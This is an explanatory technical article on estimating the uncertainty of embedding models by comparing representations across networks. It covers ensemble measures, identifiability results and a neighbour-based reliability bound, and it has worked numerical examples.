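# Comparing the internal representations of neural networks to estimate their uncertainty

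## What an embedding is, and how uncertainty is measured from outputs

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network computes from an input such as an image or a sentence. A network built to produce embeddings is called an embedding model. Inputs that the network treats as similar get embeddings that are close together, so other software can search, sort or classify inputs by comparing their embeddings. Many embedding models are trained on large unlabeled datasets, and their developers don't know in advance how other people will use them.

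Anyone who uses an embedding would like to know whether it is reliable. A common check for an ordinary classifier is to train several and see whether they agree. Embeddings from different models cannot be compared directly in this way, because they have no coordinates in common. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, by Park, Julistiono and colleagues, is a central work on this problem. It defines what it means for one input's embedding to be reliable and proposes ways to estimate that reliability. It extends *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, by Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The extended version cites work from 2026 and adds a method for people who have only one model.

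### Training without labels, and reuse under many heads

Contrastive learning is a common way to train an embedding model. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a version that trains on unlabelled photographs. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network turns each copy into a vector. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the vectors for two copies of the same photograph are close together and the vectors for copies of different photographs are further apart.

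Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ copies, and for a matching pair $i,j$ the quantity that training pushes down is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/s)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/s)}$$

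where $s$ is a constant, the temperature. The fraction is the matching copy's share of the similarity that copy $i$ has to everything else in the batch. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each matching pair competes against 16,382 other copies. (The vectors $z$ come from a small extra network on top of the embedding, which Chen and colleagues throw away after training.) The formula compares vectors only with one another, and no term in it fixes where in the space the foxes should lie.

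After training a network, researchers usually freeze its weights and train a small predictor, called a downstream head, on its embeddings for the task at hand. The head is often a single linear layer, which takes weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. Chen and colleagues trained a linear head on their frozen network using labels from ImageNet, a large image collection. The head classified 76.5% of test images correctly, the same share as ResNet-50, a standard network trained with labels throughout.

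One frozen model can support any number of heads. Models are reused this way because, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out, they are so expensive to train that the cost makes sense only if many applications share it.

A head receives only the embedding, so if the model gives two different photographs the same vector, every head gives them the same answer. Park and colleagues conclude that more labelled data for the task may not help when the problem lies in the embedding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on general-purpose models of this kind, raised the possibility of "uniform failures in adapted derivatives" of one base model and called for research into the extent to which this happens.

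Every head inherits a flaw in the embedding, but the flaw may not harm them all equally. If a model has learned to ignore colour, for example, a head that separates animals from vehicles may still work well, but a head that separates red foxes from white ones lacks the information it needs. Any sensible measure of an embedding's quality therefore has to cover multiple tasks.

### Uncertainty from a classifier's outputs

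A classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A low top probability is a sign of doubt, but a high one doesn't prove that the answer is right. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a network that is 95% confident in the wrong class gives false assurance, and its answer may go unquestioned.

Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that even an ideal classifier could not tell whether it shows a fox or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data should reduce it. The title of McAfee and Barnes's (2025) study of El Niño forecasts, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, expresses this distinction. Forecasts that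 run through the northern spring are harder for every El Niño model, so low accuracy in spring does not indicate that a particular model has high epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the question being asked. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring something further about the input, such as by taking a second, sharper photograph, can remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg call the usual split of entropy into the two kinds a modelling convention. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more critical, arguing that the field uses each word for several different mathematical quantities and then conflates them. That criticism seems right, and it is a reason to state which quantity was computed, such as a variance or an entropy, before saying which kind of uncertainty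 it is meant to capture.

The standard tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty is the deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained the same kind of network several times on the whole training set, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They averaged the networks' probabilities and recommended using five networks by default. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) reports that many medical-imaging studies use the name more loosely, for networks trained on different subsets of the data. Disagreement between the networks then reflects both the random seed and the differences in training data.

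*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that even a proper deep ensemble captures only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from randomness in training. This appears to be the larger part in the paper's experiments. Deep ensembles also take a lot of computation to train. The brain-scan ensemble in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) has only three members because each took about 29 hours to train. McAfee and Barnes trained 100 small networks and found that forecasts improved up to about 10 or 20 members and then levelled off.

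Write $p_i(c)$ for the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p(c)$ for the average over all $M$ networks. The variance of the ensemble is

$$V=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\big(p_i(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2$$

and the entropy of its averaged prediction is

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c)$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it spreads evenly. Neither formula contains the correct answer. The Brier score does:

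$$B=\sum_c\big(\bar p(c)-y(c)\big)^2$$

Here $y(c)$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong class. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide it by the number of classes, so figures from different papers may be on different scales.)

### Three classifiers and one photograph

Suppose three classifiers each estimate the probabilities that a photograph of a fox shows a fox, a dog or a cat. In that order, the first gives 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, the second 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 and the third 0.95, 0.03, 0.02. The average is 0.90, 0.06, 0.04. The variance is only 0.003, and the entropy of the average is 0.39 in natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

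Now suppose the three classifiers disagree. One gives 0.90 to fox, one gives 0.90 to dog and one gives 0.90 to cat, each leaving 0.05 for each of the other two classes. The average is one third for every class, so its entropy is at the maximum, and the variance is 0.48. Each classifier still looks about as confident as before, so the disagreement is visible only when their outputs are compared.

Two more cases help separate the measures. In the first, all three classifiers are undecided and give each class a probability of one third. In the second, they give the same probabilities as in the agreeing case but with fox and dog swapped, so they agree on the wrong animal.

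| The three classifiers | Variance | Entropy of the average | Mean of their own entropies | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree on fox (correct) | 0.003 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| split between fox, dog and cat | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| are all undecided | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| agree on dog (wrong) | 0.003 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.70 |

The entropy of the average is 1.10 for both a split and shared indecision, so it cannot distinguish them. Variance can, and so can a subtraction common in this literature, the entropy of the average minus the mean of the classifiers' own entropies. The difference is 0.70 for the split and 0 for the indecision. Many papers label the mean entropy "aleatoric" and the difference "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects to these labels because, with finite data, both numbers can be poor estimates of the quantities they are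 named after. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to separate, as in medical imaging. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that a bad scan adds noise, which is aleatoric, but may also look unlike the training data, which may make the ensemble's members diverge.

The classifiers that agree on dog have exactly the same variance and entropy as those that agree on fox. Only the Brier score changes, from 0.02 to 1.70. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes, drawing on decision theory, that entropy is the logarithmic loss one should expect if the stated probabilities are right, so it doesn't measure whether they are right.

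McAfee and Barnes use an identity in which the variance of the networks' predictions equals the average Brier score of the individual networks minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction. When the three classifiers split, their own scores average 1.15 and the ensemble scores 0.67, so the variance is 0.48. The identity holds whichever label is correct. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves the score, but not how good the averaged prediction is.

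How often networks agree on a mistake differs by field. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members which converge to similar solutions produce narrow uncertainty even around an inaccurate prediction. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in classification tests, where the share of entropy due to disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum, and members kept agreeing when the data shifted and errors grew. By contrast, McAfee and Barnes found that in simulated climates, disagreement rose along with the errors as warming moved the inputs away from the training period. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only where networks tend to make different mistakes, which has to be checked for each kind of network and data.

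### From a common output space to vectors without one

This arithmetic assumes that the second number from every classifier means the same thing, here the probability of "dog". The assumption holds because the people who labelled the training data fixed the list of classes, and every network was trained towards the same correct labels. Computing the variance on a new photograph doesn't require a label for that photograph, but the variance is meaningful because of the labels used in training.

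Nobody assigns a meaning to each number in an embedding, and there is no correct vector for a fox. Embeddings from different models lack a common output space, as do free-text answers from language models. Young-Jin Park, then a graduate student at MIT, said in MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* (2024) that the models "just output a vector, comprised of some numbers, so we can’t compare them easily". Park and colleagues also prove that models can give the same input very different vectors even when the heads built on those vectors agree completely.

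With no correct embedding to compare against, Park and colleagues judge an embedding by the predictions it supports. Their definition starts from a set of embedding models $h_1,\dots,h_M$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of downstream tasks. For every pair of a model $h_i$ and a task $t$, take the best possible head, $g_{i,t}$. Feed the input $x$ through each model and its head for the task, which yields $M$ predictions:

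$$Y_t(x)=\{g_{1,t}(h_1(x)),\dots,g_{M,t}(h_M(x))\}$$

Score these predictions with a performance measure $\text{Perf}_t$, which may use the correct answer $y_t$. Representation reliability is the average score over the tasks:

$$\text{Reli}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\text{Perf}_t\big(Y_t(x),\,y_t\big)$$

"Best" means best over the whole population of inputs for the task. Under this definition, a badly trained head doesn't make an embedding count as unreliable. The definition also excludes a head tailored to $x$ alone, which could turn almost any vector into the right answer. The ideal head isn't available in experiments, so Park and colleagues train linear heads on real data and measure reliability only approximately.

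Suppose the model that ignores colour embeds a photograph of a red fox, and the embedding is used for two tasks. When the task is to tell animals from vehicles, the heads give the right answer an average probability of 0.9, for a Brier score of 0.02. When it is to tell red foxes from white ones, the average probability is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.50. If performance is measured by the negative Brier score, so that higher is better, the embedding's reliability is the average over the two tasks, −0.26. A different choice of tasks would give the same embedding a different reliability.

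Park and colleagues offer three versions of the performance measure, each with a minus sign. For tasks that predict a quantity they use the variance of the predictions $a_1,\dots,a_M$:

$$\text{Perf}_t=-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2$$

This is the ordinary variance, written as a sum over pairs of models. For classification, the uncertainty is either the entropy of the averaged prediction or its Brier score, both defined above. Entropy and the Brier score also work with a single model, but variance doesn't, because there are no other predictions to compare.

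Park and colleagues call an embedding reliable if the models built on it consistently give accurate predictions, but only the Brier version of their measure tests accuracy. The variance version would give the best possible score to an embedding that led every head to the same wrong value, and the entropy version doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct predictions. Their main proofs concern variance, while their experiments report entropy and Brier scores, so a theorem about "reliability" in this work can be a theorem about agreement between heads.

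### Kendall's tau, distances and nearest neighbours

Computing reliability directly takes tasks, labels and trained heads, and a practitioner who is choosing an embedding model may have none of them. What is useful is a score that needs only the embeddings and still ranks inputs roughly as reliability would. The usual test of such a score is a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of inputs and ask whether the score and the measured reliability put the two in the same order. With $n$ inputs, $n_c$ pairs in the same order and $n_d$ in opposite orders, and no ties,

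$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.4 means the score orders 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Tau depends only on order, so the two quantities can be on different scales.

Most of the candidate scores depend on distances inside one model's representation space, the space in which its embeddings lie. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), so it ignores their lengths. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart by Euclidean distance and 0 apart by cosine distance. Once all vectors are rescaled to length one, the two distances rank neighbours in the same order.

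A reference set is a fixed collection of inputs that every model embeds. Under either distance, an input's *k* nearest neighbours are the *k* members of this set whose embeddings are closest to its own. Park and colleagues mostly use 100 neighbours from a reference set of 5,000 images. Each model therefore produces a list of images that contains none of the model's coordinates, and Park and colleagues' neighbourhood consistency score compares these lists between models.

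## Why the raw coordinates of two models cannot be compared

Suppose two embedding models have the same design and are trained on the same photographs, but start from different random weights. One gives a photograph of a fox the vector (1, 0) and the other gives it (0, 1). The models may treat the fox differently, or they may treat it identically and only have different axes. We can't tell which from these two vectors alone.

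### Changes that a linear head can undo

A linear head with weights $w$ gives the embedding $z$ the score $w\cdot z$, usually plus a constant. Now replace every embedding $z$ with $Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can reverse). A head with weights $A^{-\top}w$ then gives exactly the old scores:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Az)=w^{\top}A^{-1}Az=w\cdot z$$

The table applies five such changes to the embedding (3, 1), which scores 7 under a head with weights (2, 1).

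| Change to every embedding | (3, 1) becomes | Head that still gives 7 | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap the two coordinates | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | stay the same |
| rotate by 90 degrees | (−1, 3) | (−1, 2) | stay the same |
| multiply everything by 10 | (30, 10) | (0.2, 0.1) | all grow tenfold |
| double the second coordinate | (3, 2) | (2, 0.5) | change unevenly |
| add the second coordinate to the first | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | change unevenly |

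Adding the same vector to every embedding makes no difference either, because the linear head's bias term can cancel it. The head cannot make up for a lost coordinate, and it generally cannot undo a nonlinear change to the embeddings.

Scaling the axes by different amounts can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. Suppose a dog photograph lies 1 away from the fox photograph along the second axis, and a cat photograph lies 1.5 away along the first. Doubling the second coordinate moves the dog to a distance of 2, so the cat is now nearer. A linear head can still give the same answers as before if its weight on that coordinate is halved. Rotations preserve distances and neighbour lists, but other changes that a linear head can undo may not.

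Training gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. The SimCLR loss depends only on cosine similarities, so rotating all the vectors leaves it unchanged. Stretching one axis of the embedding changes the cosines between embeddings, but the loss can still stay the same, because SimCLR computes it on the output of the extra network above the embedding, whose first layer can absorb any invertible linear change to the embedding. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a simple example that applies to almost any network: swapping the incoming and outgoing connections of two neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the network's function. If those two neurons produce the embedding, the swap exchanges two of its coordinates.

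Some networks cannot produce every linear variant. Many image networks, for example, end by replacing negative numbers with zero, which rules out rotations that would make a coordinate negative. Their coordinates can still be swapped, and that alone makes a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison meaningless.

### Feature variance, and a theorem about its failure

Feature variance is what results from applying the usual ensemble variance to embeddings without aligning them first. For $M$ models with average embedding $\bar h(x)$, it is

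$$\text{FV}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|h_i(x)-\bar h(x)\|^2$$

A low value is supposed to mean that the embedding is reliable. The formula requires all the embeddings to have the same length, so it can't be computed for one model with 512 coordinates and another with 2,048.

Suppose model 2 gives the fox the embedding (1, 0) and its head has weights (2, 1), so the fox's score is 2. Model 1 has the same embedding space and head, both rotated by 90 degrees. It gives the fox the embedding (0, 1), its head has weights (−1, 2), and the score is again 2. The average embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and each model's embedding lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the feature variance is 0.5, although the variance of the scores is zero.

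With this pair of models, feature variance equals half the squared length of the embedding for every input. It therefore ranks inputs by embedding length, and if both models rescale their vectors to length one, it equals 0.5 for every input.

Park and colleagues prove a general version. Their main text states it informally as Theorem 1, and their appendix gives the exact statement as Theorem 5. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the representation space and $\text{diam}(\mathcal{Z})$ its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. The theorem has two conditions:

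- The collection of heads is closed under linear maps: if it contains $g$, it also contains the head that first applies a linear map $A$ and then $g$.
- For any two points of $\mathcal{Z}$, some invertible linear map takes one to the other while keeping every point of $\mathcal{Z}$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$.

Then for any test input $x^*$ and any number $c<(\text{diam}(\mathcal{Z})/2)^2$, there exist embedding functions $h_1,\dots,h_{2M}$ whose feature variance at $x^*$ is at least $c$, but whose optimal heads $g_{i,t}$ have zero prediction variance at $x^*$ for every downstream task $t$.

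The proof builds such models:

1. Pick two points $z_1$ and $z_2$ that are almost as far apart as the space allows.
2. Choose two models so that $h_1(x^*)=z_1$ and $h_2(x^*)=z_2$, and so that $h_1(x)=A\,h_2(x)$ for every input $x$, with $A$ invertible. The feature variance at $x^*$ is then $\|z_1-z_2\|^2/4$, which can come as close to $(\text{diam}(\mathcal{Z})/2)^2$ as desired.
3. For some task, let $g_1$ be an optimal head for $h_1$. Then $g_1\circ A$, which applies $A$ and then $g_1$, is an optimal head for $h_2$. If some other head $g'$ did better on $h_2$, then $g'\circ A^{-1}$ would make the same predictions from $h_1$ and would beat $g_1$, which contradicts the choice of $g_1$.
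4. The second model's prediction is $g_1(A\,h_2(x^*))=g_1(h_1(x^*))$, the same as the first model's.
5. To get $2M$ models, use $M$ copies of each.

If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the whole space of $d$-number vectors, its diameter is infinite and the feature variance can be arbitrarily large. The zero vector is an exception to the second condition, because every linear map sends it to itself. If all embeddings have length one, the diameter is 2 and $c$ must be below 1, so the informal Theorem 1, which allows any constant, is too broad in this case. For example, suppose a second model outputs the negative of every vector from the first. The feature variance is then 1 for every input, which is the maximum, and a head only has to flip the signs of its weights to compensate.

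Because the predictions are identical, their entropy and Brier scores are identical too, whether or not the predictions are right.

The first condition fails when training penalises large head weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. In the rotation example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights makes no difference, because the sum is 5 for both heads. But suppose model 1 had shrunk the first coordinate to a tenth of its size instead of rotating the space. The matching head would need weights of (20, 1), whose squares sum to 401. A penalised fit would have smaller weights and make different predictions. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can break the equivalence even for a rotation, since turning (2, 1) by 45 degrees changes the sum of absolute values from 3 to about 2.83.

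The theorem proves that such models exist, but not how often training produces them, and real networks trained from different seeds won't be exact linear copies of each other. Feature variance could in principle still work tolerably well on real ensembles, but it mostly did poorly in Park and colleagues' experiments with separately trained models.

### Identical coordinates among different neighbours

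Feature variance can also be low when the models disagree. Park and colleagues describe a fox photograph that gets the same coordinates from two models but lies among photographs of dogs in one space and photographs of cats in the other.

Suppose two models both embed a photograph of a fox at (1, 0). In the first model, photographs of dogs cluster around (1, 0) and photographs of cats around (0, 1). In the second model, the two clusters are swapped. The fox's feature variance across the models is zero, which suggests a perfectly reliable embedding, even though the first model places the fox with the dogs and the second places it with the cats.

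Suppose we train a head in each space on the dogs and cats to decide whether an animal belongs to the dog family, as foxes do. A suitable head has weights (1, −1) in the first space and (−1, 1) in the second. The fox scores 1 in the first space, which means yes, and −1 in the second, which means no. The logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

The length of the embedding is 1 in both spaces, and its distance to the nearest reference photograph is small in both, so these two single-model scores can't be used to detect the problem either. Averaging either score over the two models doesn't help, because neither score identifies which photograph was nearby.

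Swapping the second model's coordinates aligns its dogs and cats with the first model's. This moves the fox to (0, 1) and raises the feature variance from 0 to 0.5. In the rotation example, turning model 1 back by 90 degrees lowers the variance from 0.5 to 0. The raw variance therefore depends on both the choice of axes, which a head can undo, and the fox's position relative to other inputs, which affects what heads predict.

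### When training determines an embedding up to a linear map

The theorem of Park and colleagues assumes that two models are related by a linear map. Identifiability theory studies when trained models must be related in this way. In statistics, a model is identifiable if its output distribution determines its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the outputs. Roeder and colleagues therefore require only that the output distribution determine the embedding function up to an invertible linear map.

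Their result covers models that choose among a set $S$ of possible answers with the probability

$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the answer $y$, sometimes called its unembedding. In a classifier, $g(y)$ is the set of final-layer weights for class $y$. In a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), it is the vector for token $y$.

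Suppose two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, give every answer the same probability. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two answers $a$ and $b$ is also the same in both. Taking logarithms removes the denominator and leaves

$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

If the embeddings have $m$ coordinates, $m$ different pairs of answers give $m$ such equations. With the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and the matrix $L^{-\top}L'^{\top}$ is the same for every input.

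The invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, needs at least $m+1$ different answers to give $m$ independent differences between them, where $m$ is the number of coordinates in the embedding. The smallest GPT-2 model easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its embedding has nine coordinates or fewer, which excludes most practical image classifiers.

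The theorem also assumes that the two output distributions are exactly equal, and it applies only to inputs that the data distribution can produce. It does not guarantee that the same linear map holds for inputs unlike the training data, which are often the ones for which people want an uncertainty estimate.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which gives an average correlation of 1 when one set of embeddings is a linear map of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the correlation between two separately trained networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained contrastive networks to match the top and bottom parts of small photographs. Correlation increased with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged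 from 64 to 8,192.

In a comparison of the four released sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last-layer embeddings were much more strongly correlated between sizes than embeddings from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, whose output enters directly into the formula for the probabilities.

This restriction matters for embedding models. SimCLR's loss has the same general form, but researchers keep the embeddings from an earlier layer than the one that produces the vectors in the loss.

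A newer theorem by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, deals with earlier layers. It allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$: after the best permitted transformation, the embeddings from two ideal training runs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on essentially every input from the data distribution. The theorem assumes that the network's final outputs are the same in every run. It then bounds the difference at an earlier layer, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, by

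$$\varepsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model and $L$ (a number here, not a matrix) measures how much the later part of the network stretches or shrinks distances. If it preserves distances exactly, $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero. At $L=0.1$ the square root is already 0.46.

The theorem rules out uneven stretching at the earlier layer because it assumes that the later layers cannot compensate for much of it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test, although several common training techniques push networks towards satisfying it. They also cite an earlier result that determines contrastive embeddings up to a rotation, reflection or shift. That result relies on an assumption about the true factors behind the data, which nobody can check without knowing them.

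Consistency between training runs (statistical identifiability) is different from recovering the real factors behind the data (structural identifiability), because models can reproduce the same flawed embedding every time.

### Models with nearly equal outputs

Separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal output distributions. Nearly equal distributions imply nearly linear relations between the networks' embeddings only under some measures of closeness.

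Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the same family of models as Roeder and colleagues. They begin with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal. They prove that it can be arbitrarily small for two models whose embeddings are not linear maps of each other, if there are at least $m+1$ possible answers.

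This construction resembles the dog-and-cat example. In the first model, the answer vectors $g(y)$ all have the same length but point in different directions, and each input's embedding points mostly towards the vector of the right answer. The second model assigns the same directions to the answers in a different order and moves the input embeddings to match. Trucks, for example, may lie between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident in the same answer for each input. The models then disagree only about answers with almost no probability, which barely affect the KL divergence.

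In a simulation of this construction, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still arrange their classes in unrelated ways.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but placed the truck cluster between different neighbours, and the correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, and the embeddings had only two coordinates, which left few possible positions for each cluster. It still shows that networks can perform similarly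 and have dissimilar embeddings.

The same paper contains a useful decomposition. For any two models in the family that satisfy the diversity condition,

$$f(x)=\tilde A f'(x)+r(x)$$

The matrix $\tilde A$ is the same for all inputs, while the remainder $r(x)$ depends on how the models' log-probabilities differ and contains the differences specific to each input. If the models' distributions are equal, the remainder is zero. An ensemble of such models would provide no information about uncertainty, because its members would agree completely once aligned. Feature variance cannot separate $r(x)$ from the effect of $\tilde A$.

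Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, that does limit how dissimilar the embeddings can be. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity is at most $2m\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. Because the measure can't exceed 1, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2m)$, which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 networks didn't meet this condition even with two coordinates. In simulations, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar embeddings.

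A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the model converts them to probabilities, and the logit distance is the root mean squared difference between two models' logits. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation if the logits vary enough in every direction. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no answer's probability falls below some positive number $\tau$, and even then the bound on the squared logit distance is

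$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL}$$

With 1,000 classes, $\tau$ can be at most 0.001, so a KL divergence of 0.01 only keeps the squared logit distance below about 1,900.

The follow-up also tested how this affects heads on new tasks. Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", some by minimising the KL divergence and others by matching logits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two kinds of student had similar accuracy (48% and 49%), but the correlation between student and teacher embeddings was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the logit-matching students.

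On a set of synthetic bird images, the teacher learned both the species and an attribute such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence did at least as well as the teacher on species, but linear heads on their embeddings predicted the attribute barely better than random guessing among 33 values. The better logit-matching students came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attribute. Two models can therefore agree on the task they were trained for even when their embeddings differ greatly in how useful they are for another task.

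## What shared neighbours can and cannot guarantee

Subtracting one model's vector from another's gives little information, but distances within a single model and differences between two predictions are meaningful. Park and colleagues connect these two comparisons through an anchor, a reference input that lies close to the test input in every model.

Suppose the test input is a photograph of a fox, and the reference set contains a second fox photograph. If model 1 places the two close together, a head built on model 1 will give similar answers for both, as long as small changes in the embedding don't change its output much. The same goes for model 2. If the two heads also agree about the second photograph, they can't disagree much about the first. This holds no matter where each model places foxes in its own embedding space.

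### A bound from one anchor

Theorem 2 of Park and colleagues puts numbers on this argument. Write $f_i(x)=g_{i,t}(h_i(x))$ for the prediction that model $i$ and its best head for task $t$ make for the input $x$. Let $x^*$ be the test input and $x^r$ the anchor. The theorem uses three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is a distance such that the anchor lies within $\varepsilon$ of the test input in every model.
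- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $M$ models' predictions for the anchor.
- $L$ is the heads' Lipschitz constant: moving an embedding by a distance $d$ changes any head's prediction by at most $Ld$.

The variance of the predictions for the test input then satisfies

$$\text{Var}_i\big(f_i(x^*)\big)\le\big(\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon+\sigma\big)^2$$

The proof compares two models at a time:

1. In each model, the test input and the anchor are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so the model's predictions for them differ by at most $L\varepsilon$.
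2. Getting from model $i$'s prediction for the test input to model $j$'s takes three steps: to model $i$'s prediction for the anchor, across to model $j$'s prediction for the anchor, and back to the test input. By the triangle inequality, $\|f_i(x^*)-f_j(x^*)\|\le 2L\varepsilon+d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the two models' predictions for the anchor.
3. Squaring the right-hand side gives $4L^2\varepsilon^2+4L\varepsilon\,d_{ij}+d_{ij}^2$.
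4. The variance is the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, divided by $M^2$. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the first term contributes at most $2L^2\varepsilon^2$. The last contributes exactly $\sigma^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the middle one to $2\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon\sigma$. These three add up to the square in the theorem.

No step subtracts a vector in one space from a vector in another.

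With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the bound is $(0.141+0.05)^2$, or about 0.037. The variance at the anchor is only 0.0025, so most of the bound comes from the distance between the two photographs.

The factor $\sqrt2$ is unnecessary. Model $i$'s prediction for the test input equals its prediction for the anchor plus a change of length at most $L\varepsilon$. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, so the variance is at most $(L\varepsilon+\sigma)^2$, which is 0.0225 in this example. This tighter bound isn't in the paper, and it doesn't affect what the theorem is used for.

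For a linear head with one output, $L$ is the length of the weight vector. With several outputs, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. For heads with several layers, Park and colleagues multiply the layers' factors. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so a logistic head with weights of length 4 has $L=1$. On embeddings of length one, and with no bias term, that head can output probabilities between about 0.02 and 0.98, so $L=1$ still allows confident predictions. Rescaling the embeddings leaves $L\varepsilon$ unchanged, because if every vector grows tenfold, $\varepsilon$ grows tenfold and the matching head's $L$ shrinks to a tenth.

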